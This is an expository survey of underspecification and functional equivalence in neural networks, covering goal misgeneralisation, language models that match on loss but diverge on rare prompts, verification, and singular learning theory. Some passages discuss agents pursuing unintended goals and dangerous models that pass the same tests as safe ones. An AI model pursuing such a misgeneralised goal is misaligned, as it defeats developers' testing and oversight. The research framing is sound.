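*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the kind used in training. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate and the time a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious time. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. The early case counts are the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second.

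D'Amour and colleagues found a close counterpart of the two-feature example in genetics. A polygenic risk score adds up the contributions of many genetic variants, some of which are so highly correlated that the data barely distinguish them. They built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice among the correlated variants. The scores did about equally well on British participants, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. A score's performance in the British group poorly predicted its performance in the non-British group (rank correlation 0.135).

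The same thing happens when only the random seed changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. On the standard ImageNet test images, mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Equal accuracy does not even imply agreement on the tested inputs. On average, two of these networks gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings.

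D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault that any model must have to fit the training data best. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink helped predict the diagnosis. The most accurate model on that data had to use it, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. In an underspecified problem, a model with the desired behaviour fits the data as well as the others do, but nothing in the data makes training select it.

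### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in agents trained by reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

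The coin and the right-hand end correspond to x₁ and x₂. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the end both succeed on every training level. They come apart on a level with the coin in the middle, so they are different functions. (Several reward functions can also fit one and the same policy, and that ambiguity would remain even if the policy were known completely.)

Changing D so that the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a later agent, ACE, continued to learn on the test levels without reward information and generalised to the intended goal.

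Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always coincided in training, so the training reward did not favour either one.

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply moving right. To test this, the researchers let it pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet its critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall. An analyst who treated the critic's values as the agent's objective would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

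### Language models with nearly equal loss

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, and developers usually judge it by how well those probabilities fit real text. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, weighting each text by how often it occurs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models can have a negligible KL divergence between them and still behave very differently on rare prompts.

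They trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that already broke the second rule, such as those beginning abaa, and counted how often the completed string still obeyed the first. No training string begins like this, so the training data do not determine how to continue it. For comparison, they trained other versions on additional examples that taught the model to obey or break the first rule after such prompts.

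| Training | Validation loss | Completions with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that obey the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The behaviour differs although the losses are almost the same. Even among ordinary training runs with different random seeds, the share ranged from 34% to 63%.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove a result about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a model that can do this in a simplified statistical setting. For any divergence above zero and any sufficiently long list of examples, they construct a second model that stays within that divergence of the original but gets the answer wrong. The second model copies the first except on prompts of this form, where it makes the second most likely answer the most likely one.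 The divergence is at most about 0.69 times the total probability of such prompts, which shrinks exponentially as the list grows. If such prompts make up a billionth of all text, the divergence is less than a billionth, although the second model fails on every one of them. A low loss therefore does not rule out such a model, though the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

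### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An observer may be able to predict more by assuming that the agent is competent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that makes the best decision according to its internal model of cause and effect. They assume that the observer can see the quantity the agent maximises, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

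In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients of five equally common types, which the observer cannot tell apart. Two of the types have blood pressure at a certain level, Z = 1. Treatment 1 works for both of those types, and treatment 0 works for only one. Doctors now want to use the system on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has set to Z = 1. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond to either treatment at that level, so treatment 1 could work for two to five of the types, and treatment 0 for one to four. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that match all the observations but lead to opposite choices.

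| Internal model | Treatment 0 works, if Z = 1 for everyone | Treatment 1 works, if Z = 1 for everyone | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Their first theorem covers the case where someone fixes a variable at a known value. The observer can then rule out a decision if and only if its best case, over all internal models that fit the observations, is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Here, the worst case for treatment 1 is 40% and the best case for treatment 0 is 80%, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. The ranges would be narrower if Z = 1 had been common in the original patients, because less would be unknown. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows them.

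The paper also shows that if the observer knows which variables a change will affect but not how, they cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen. The same holds if the agent maximises a proxy for the observed quantity and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. If the observer knows the relation, some prediction is possible, but the bounds are wider.

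These limits apply to black-box observers. Models A and B lead to different policies, so the observer is uncertain about which function the agent computes. Someone with the weights could run the network on the new situation and see its decision.

### Having the weights without knowing the function

White-box access lets us answer questions about particular inputs, but questions about all inputs can be much harder. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. One such question is whether a collision-avoidance network ever advises a pilot to hold course when another aircraft is close. A proposed input is easy to check, but no known method can efficiently find one, or show that none exists, in every case.

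The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results. With n clauses, the sum can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so anyone who could always tell whether the network ever outputs n could solve every such puzzle.

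The inputs are real numbers, so the constraints must also force each one to be 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring the sum to equal ½ is enough. (Katz and colleagues use an expression that also allows values such as x = ½, but replacing it with this one repairs the proof.) Every weight in the resulting network is simple and can be inspected, but finding out whether the network ever outputs n may still be infeasible when the puzzle is large.

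NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but the Reluplex algorithm can ignore most of them. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies as it searches, and splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks of this size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the algorithm to verify convolutional networks.

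Proof time rises quickly as a property covers more inputs. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that small disturbances could not change the network's advice, and about four hours when the disturbances could be ten times larger. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness across all inputs at once only for small networks. That check places two copies of a network side by side and searches for similar inputs that produce different outputs. The same setup would check whether two different networks compute the same function if both received the same input.

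### Is a model's identity a convention?

In *Position*, Glukhov (2026) argues that whether two trained models are "the same" is a matter of convention. Tests on a finite set of inputs can show that two models differ, but never that they compute the same function. Internal structure does not settle the matter either, because reordering units or rotating internal vectors can change the weights without changing the function. Glukhov concludes that anyone who calls two models the same should say in what sense, such as similar behaviour over a stated range of inputs, equal weights after a stated normalisation (for example, sorting the hidden units into a fixed order), or the same training process. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers to identify AI systems and make them traceable.

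This is good advice, because a model whose weights have been rounded to save memory may count as the same model for one purpose and a different one for another. But Glukhov also writes that functional identity is "undetermined, not merely difficult to empirically verify", which goes further than the argument from finite testing supports, since that argument concerns only verification. People choose which kind of sameness to ask about, but whether two networks have it is a matter of fact. In particular, whether they give the same output on every input does not depend on what anyone has tested.

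Testing can sometimes prove that two models compute the same function. If we know that both have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, matching outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) prove that they agree on every input. Comparing weights can also prove that two networks compute the same function, if the weights are equal or differ only by a known symmetry. Redundancy only prevents us from concluding that two networks compute different functions because their weights differ.

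This distinction matters for the worry that a dangerous system could look just like a safe one in testing. If two networks are in the same fibre of μ, they give the same harmful outputs, even on untested inputs. A safe network and a dangerous one that pass the same tests therefore usually compute different functions but lie in the same fibre of μ_D, like the policy that heads for the coin and the one that heads for the end of the level. Better-chosen tests can tell them apart. The main exception is when developers change the weights after testing. Reizinger and colleagues point out that networks with the same function can respond differently to the same further training, so two networks that start in one fibre of μ may end up in different ones.

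## Networks that compute the same function in different ways

Some changes to a network's weights leave the function it computes unchanged because they only relabel its parts, as when two hidden units swap places. Others give the network a different mechanism that still produces the same output for every input.

### Relabelling and reorganisation

Two networks, each with two hidden units and no activation function, can compute 3x + 3y in different ways. The "add-first" network has hidden activations (x + y, 0) and multiplies the first by 3. The "triple-first" network has hidden activations (3x, 3y) and adds them. Their outputs are the same for every x and y, but someone with white-box access can tell them apart by intervening, for example by setting one hidden unit to zero. In the add-first network, zeroing the first unit makes the output 0, and zeroing the second changes nothing. In the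 triple-first network, zeroing the first unit makes the output 3y, and zeroing the second makes it 3x. No pairing of the two networks' units makes these results match.

If we swap the two units of the triple-first network along with their weights, and pair each unit with its moved copy, every intervention has the same effect in both versions. The same is true of a rescaled ReLU unit if we convert between scales. For example, when the copy's incoming weights are twice as large, setting its activation to 2 corresponds to setting the original's to 1.

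These cases suggest a way to tell whether two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by relabelling. They do if their internal parts can be matched, with a fixed conversion between activations, so that both networks respond alike to the same interventions. If no such matching exists, they organise the computation differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) draws a similar distinction, noting that two representations can be equivalent under observation and still differ under intervention.

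The criterion applies to the two delivery robots that always choose the same route. If their weights differ only by relabelling, nothing inside them could justify an analyst in giving them different aims. But suppose one robot has a component that tracks fuel and the other has none. Artificially raising that component's value might change the first robot's route, and no intervention on the second would correspond to it. (Whether such a component would amount to an objective is a further question.)

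### Two-layer linear networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly which weights compute the same function in networks of the form W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ turns the input into a vector of hidden activations, and W₂ turns that vector into the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q.

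They compare the hidden layers using a *representational similarity matrix*, a table of the dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs. Rotating all the hidden vectors together does not change this table, but other choices of Q can.

For example, let W₁ and W₂ both have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The network multiplies its first input by 4 and leaves its second input unchanged. Let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then QW₁ has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), W₂Q⁻¹ has rows (2, −2) and (0, 1), and their product is still W₂W₁. We call the original network "separate" because each hidden unit handles one input, and we call the new one "mixed".

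| | Separate network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Dot product of those vectors | 0 | 2 |
| Output for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output for (0, 1) with the first hidden unit deleted | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Mean squared error with random noise of size 0.1 in every weight | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Output for (0, 1) after one training step on (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1) |

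The training step in the last row uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 to move the output for (1, 0) from (4, 0) towards (5, 0). In the separate network, this doesn't change the output for the other input. In the mixed network, both inputs activate the first hidden unit, so changing that unit's outgoing weights for one input also changes the output for the other.

Setting the hidden vector to h in the separate network has the same effect as setting it to Qh in the mixed one, so the mixed network is a relabelling of the separate one if a matching may combine units, but not if each unit must correspond to a single unit. The unit-by-unit comparison is the relevant one for damage to single units, noise in single weights and gradient descent, because all three depend on the coordinates. The add-first and triple-first networks do not match under either standard, because the add-first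 hidden layer keeps only the sum of the inputs.

Braun and colleagues group the weight settings that best fit the training data into four overlapping classes. In the table below, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class | What the weights also minimise | One similarity matrix for the whole class? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the product W₂W₁ | No |
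| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activations on the training data, plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

All least-squares solutions compute the same function, but their hidden layers can be almost arbitrary. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors formed an elephant when plotted. They call such representations task-agnostic. Representations in the two minimum-norm classes are task-specific, because the training data fix the hidden vectors up to rotation and reflection, and therefore fix the similarity matrix. If the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the separate network belongs to both classes, because its weights have a total size of 10, the smallest possible for this function, compared with 15 for the mixed network.

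The effect of input noise on the expected error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so every least-squares solution is equally robust to it, whether or not its representation is task-specific. Weight noise affects these solutions differently because W₂ amplifies errors in W₁, and errors in W₂ matter more when the hidden activations are large. Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under weight noise. A linear network therefore needs a task-specific representation to be as robust as possible to weight noise, but not to perform well on new data.

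When the researchers moved the weights at random through the set of equivalent solutions, a linear decoder fitted to the original hidden layer quickly became inaccurate, even though the network's outputs never changed.

### One hidden layer with an activation function

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. This preserved the predicted label of every training image, but not the exact function. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating units or adding units with no outgoing weight. Adding noise to the weights generally made the resulting networks lose accuracy faster than the originals.

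*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function. It shows that a broad class of parameter symmetries affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. A feature here is one unit's activations across the inputs. Each unit contributes separately to the similarity matrix, so a unit with large enough incoming weights can dominate the matrix even if its outgoing weight is zero and it contributes nothing to the output.

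Wider networks can contain more such units. For ReLU and similar activation functions, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of similarity scores between a network's hidden layer and any fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a limit. They also prove that this limit does not depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most the number of input dimensions plus one, a wide enough network can typically have a score arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 while still computing the same function.

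A difference in similarity scores is thus weak evidence of a different mechanism. Deleting the unit with no outgoing weight would not change any output, however much that unit had altered the similarity matrix. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under conditions on the network's features, choosing the smallest weights can restore a single similarity matrix. With those weights, the network represents each feature in proportion to its contribution to the output. The theory covers the variation that the listed symmetries produce, and they do not claim that these symmetries account for the whole fibre.

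### One image from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that generate images. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so a single image shows its output for every position. Each hidden unit's activations also form an image, so researchers can see how the network builds its output.

The main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm varied the underlying networks. The researchers converted the skull network into a standard layered form without altering its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

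In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only in the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because the network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

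Changing a single weight shows how the two networks differ. Gradually changing one weight of the evolved network opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, such changes always produce meaningless distortions and almost always break the symmetry. The researchers chose the paper's examples to show both networks at their best, and they also published the complete set.

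Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might have the same tidy features in a different basis, in which case rotating its hidden activations would reveal them. They plotted the principal components of the activations, and they also moved all the weights at once in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of basis. The evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways, and the trained one still broke up. These tests make it unlikely that the trained network has the same features in a different linear basis, but "recognisable" is a judgement by eye, and the evidence comes from a handful of images. The evolved networks also had an advantage, because users had selected over many generations for variations that people find meaningful.

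Gradient descent does not always produce the patchwork. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, and gave one of them an extra loss that rewards hidden activations that a second network can easily compress. The two butterflies are nearly identical, but the network with the extra loss has much more regular hidden patterns. With the same kind of loss, a transformer learning division modulo 97 needed about a twelfth as many training steps to generalise.

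### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have had a longer dispute about how networks perform *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one.

The trained networks place each number at a point on a circle, and usually use several circles with different spacings. In the *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. In the *pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add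 up to 4 on the dial, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. Finding the answer from the midpoint requires only an absolute value, which ReLU units can easily compute.

The pizza algorithm has difficulty with opposite points. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for the *logits*, the scores a network gives to each possible answer c, reflect this. With w as the angle between consecutive numbers, they are

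clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is near zero when a and b are almost opposite, and the network compensates by combining circles with different spacings. A clock network and a pizza network produce different logits, so they compute the same function only if we treat the highest-scoring answer as the output.

Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention behaved as if they used the clock algorithm, and that transformers with constant attention, which weights all positions equally, behaved as if they used the pizza algorithm. When they kept only one circle in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain values of a − b. When they kept only one circle in the ordinary-attention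 network, its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this suggests. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare how the networks compute the answer to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in a trained network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together identify the answer. On this account, clock and pizza circuits are two implementations of one abstract algorithm.

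*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the clock does not occur naturally in these networks. The researchers grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole, at the first layer after attention. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the inputs to those neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle a clock would produce. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of trained networks, the statistics for ordinary and constant attention were almost the same.

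This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer represent the numbers in the same way at that layer. It does not show that they respond alike to interventions, and the two kinds responded differently when Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle. The number of algorithms also depends on the level of description. The networks share one abstract template, but a description that includes how each network combines its inputs may still need two algorithms. The terminology is also unsettled. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still treat the pizza as a separate computation and checked that their own networks did not use it.

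### Damage and further training

Even networks that share an algorithm can react differently to damage. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers. Ordinary training left many neurons in the first layer nearly unused, with the layer's outgoing weights as concentrated as if they were spread equally over about 154 neurons. Rescaling the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron raised this number to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same algorithm, based on angles and frequencies.

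The distributed networks were more robust to the deletion of random neurons. The concentrated networks tolerated more pruning (the deliberate removal of unneeded parts) and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting unused neurons. The two groups did not compute exactly the same function, since average test accuracy was 99.8% for the concentrated networks and 97.6% for the distributed ones. But the researchers could also redistribute a trained network's weights without reducing its accuracy.

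Further training can reveal differences in how networks are organised, even when it covers only some of the inputs. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared two kinds of ReLU network that compute |x|. They built one kind by hand so that a single weight controls the slope on both sides of zero, while the other kind learned the function by ordinary training. They then trained both kinds on non-negative inputs only, first towards a slightly different slope and then back to the original, repeating this cycle many times. Because this training included no negative inputs, any change in a network's outputs for them is forgetting.

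The hand-built networks forgot much less. The same was true of Picbreeder networks compared with gradient-trained copies of their images. The advantage has limits, because a new slope too far from the old one can break the shared structure, as can data that violate the symmetry. Lehman and Stanley also trained new networks to imitate the internal representations of the well-organised ones, and this reduced forgetting too. That supports their view that the representation itself reduces forgetting, rather than something else about how the original networks were made.

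Two networks can respond differently to training even if they use the same mechanism. In the one-unit network a·ReLU(wx), the settings (a, w) = (3, 2) and (6, 1) differ only by rescaling. A small gradient step changes the slope aw in proportion to a² + w², which is 13 for the first setting and 37 for the second. With the same data and learning rate, the second network's slope therefore changes nearly three times as fast at first.

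### Frozen systems and deployed ones

Kumar and colleagues raise an obvious objection: if the skull looks right, it shouldn't matter how the network draws it. For a frozen network whose function is completely known, the objection is correct about behaviour, because the function already determines every output, whatever the mechanism.

Developers usually change deployed systems by fine-tuning them, editing them or rounding their weights. Each of these operations acts on the weights, so two systems that compute the same function beforehand can compute different functions afterwards, as Bento and Seabra's rotated and unrotated models did after rounding. Nobody could predict this difference from the systems' past behaviour alone, because they had behaved identically.

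No one knows the full function of a large model either. Its mechanism is evidence about what it does on inputs that haven't been tested. Lehman and Stanley point out that, between −1 and 1, the function |x| is identical to a triangle wave, a repeating zigzag. At x = 2, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0. Tests between −1 and 1 can't show which of the two a network computes, but an observer who found a repeating component inside the network would have reason to expect an output of 0 at x = 2.

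## Which of the equivalent settings training tends to find

A search over weights has more chances to find a function that many weight settings compute. For example, the one-unit network a·ReLU(wx) has nine settings in which a and w are each 1, 2 or 3. If we pick one of these at random, 6·max(x, 0) has probability 2/9, because (2, 3) and (3, 2) both compute it, while 4·max(x, 0) has probability 1/9. The nine settings are equally likely, so this difference comes from the realisation map.

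A *prior* is a probability distribution set before any data arrive, so choosing weights at random produces a prior over functions. Data then exclude some functions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. If we learn that the slope is above 3, only 4, 6 and 9 remain, and a slope of 6 now has probability 1/2.

Redundancy favours some functions over others only if their sets of equivalent settings differ in size. In a tanh network with ten hidden units, every function that needs all ten has the same number of equivalent settings, about 3.7 billion, so reordering units and flipping signs give none of these functions an advantage. If a function needs only nine units, the tenth can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights, so the function's equivalent settings form continuous families rather than isolated points.

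### The learning coefficient and free energy

A fibre usually has no volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory therefore measures the volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost as well as the best one.

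Suppose w₁ and w₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The settings with w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The settings with w₁² ≤ ε form a strip of area 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. Murfet explains on AXRP that λ = k/2 for a loss that locally looks like a sum of k squares. Other shapes give other values, such as λ = 1/6 for the loss w⁶, because w⁶ ≤ ε whenever w is within ε^(1/6) of zero.

The logarithmic factors appear where pieces of a fibre cross. In the one-unit network, the settings that compute the zero function form two crossing lines, and the loss around them is proportional to a²w². The area where a²w² ≤ ε is 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is still 1/2, but the area is larger than that of the strip.

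Murfet and Troiani (2026) define λ formally in *Programs as Singularities*. They integrate the loss raised to a power z over the weights, and the largest z at which the resulting formula becomes infinite is −λ. For the loss w₁², the integral of |w₁|^(2z) from −1 to 1 is 2/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2.

In Bayesian inference, the *posterior* is the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. It is proportional to the prior times the probability that the weights give to the data. If L is the average negative log-probability per example, n examples have probability e^(−nL). Integrating this over a region of weights, with the prior, gives the region's share of the posterior before normalisation. The negative logarithm of that share is the *free energy*, and Watanabe showed that for large n it is approximately

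nL + λ log n,

where L is now the loss at the best setting in the region. The second term has a simple explanation. After n examples, a setting is still plausible if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such settings is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

For n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2. Two regions with the same L, one with λ = 1 and the other with λ = 1/2, differ in free energy by half that, or about 4.6. The region with λ = 1/2 therefore has about e^4.6, or 100, times as much posterior probability. Computing the integrals for w₁² + w₂² and w₁² exactly over the square gives a ratio of 113. The estimate differs because the formula leaves out constant terms.

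A low λ can also outweigh a worse fit when data is limited. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one but a λ 10 lower. The simple solution has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, a threshold that depends on both differences. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) worry that the behaviour developers intend might be the accurate, complicated solution, and that training might settle on a simple shortcut instead.

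### Two settings that compute the same function

When two settings compute the same function, they have the same L on every dataset. Their neighbourhoods can still have different learning coefficients.

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit with activation wx, and outputs a₁wx and a₂wx. Both outputs are zero for every x at the settings (a₁, a₂, w) = (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the correct outputs are zero, the loss is proportional to w²(a₁² + a₂²). Near (1, 0, 0) this is approximately w², so λ = 1/2. Near (0, 0, 1) it is approximately a₁² + a₂², so λ = 1. After 10,000 examples, a Bayesian posterior therefore puts roughly 100 times as much probability near (1, 0, 0) as near (0, 0, 1).

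The two settings also have different mechanisms. With (1, 0, 0), the hidden activation is always 0, while with (0, 0, 1) it equals x but has no effect on the outputs. Forcing the hidden activation to 1 gives outputs of (1, 0) in the first setting and (0, 0) in the second.

Data can favour one of two settings that make identical predictions because the data rule out more settings near one than near the other. They rule out more around (0, 0, 1), where two weights have to stay near zero, than around the other setting, where only one does. The posterior responds to how much small changes in the weights worsen the fit, much as Braun and colleagues' linear networks responded to weight noise.

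Murfet and Troiani apply this to computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules, which give the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move for each current symbol and state. Murfet and Troiani replace each entry in this discrete table with a probability distribution, which makes the table a point in a continuous space. A simulator samples from the distribution each time it reads an entry, so it occasionally misreads a slightly noisy table. The loss near a correct program then depends on which misreadings change the program's output.

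Murfet and Troiani's main example accepts any string of A's and B's that contains an A. Its table has six rules, and there are 30 ways to misread a single entry. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two, and found that only six of the 30 misreadings could change an output if they happened once. Some of these six have effects proportional to one another, so the loss curves upward in only four independent directions out of 30.

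They also prove that error tolerance limits λ. If only d kinds of misreading can occur, and a program still gives the right output after any C of these misreadings, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). No single misreading of the other 24 kinds changes the output, so the bound with C = 1 is 24/4 = 6, compared with the general bound of 24/2 = 12.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between two programs with the same predictive function. This follows from the free-energy formula whenever the programs have different learning coefficients (λ). They do not show such a difference between the two machines they compare for the A-and-B task, one of which Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) had found by random sampling in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*. They compare the machines for one kind of misreading, where both have λ = 1/2. The two-output network above is a case where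 λ does differ.

The setting limits what can be concluded about programs in general. The programs have to agree only on a finite set of inputs and within a fixed number of steps, so they may differ elsewhere. The learning coefficient λ also depends on how the simulator reads the table, so a program has no single learning coefficient of its own. Murfet and Troiani point out that a simulator that recognised part of a program and looked up the answer would completely hide that part's structure.

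### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Developers train large models by gradient descent, which does not sample from a posterior. In the earlier model with two features that were always equal, gradient descent stopped at the first perfect setting it reached, so the volume around the other perfect settings had no effect on the result. Murfet says on AXRP that applying the theory's predictions to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, "is not a theoretically justified step".

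Some evidence suggests that gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment on transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their prompts. During training, the models first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. A Bayesian posterior would move between these solutions in the same order as it received more data. However, the two solutions compute different functions, so the experiment does not show that gradient descent would choose between two implementations of one function as a posterior would.

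The free-energy formula also holds only in the limit of unlimited data with a fixed number of weights. For the loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂², the exact value of λ is 1, because both weights affect the loss. But with 10,000 examples, moving w₂ anywhere between −1 and 1 changes the log-probability of the data by at most 0.01. The posterior therefore behaves as if w₂ had no effect and λ were 1/2, until the number of examples n is well over a million.

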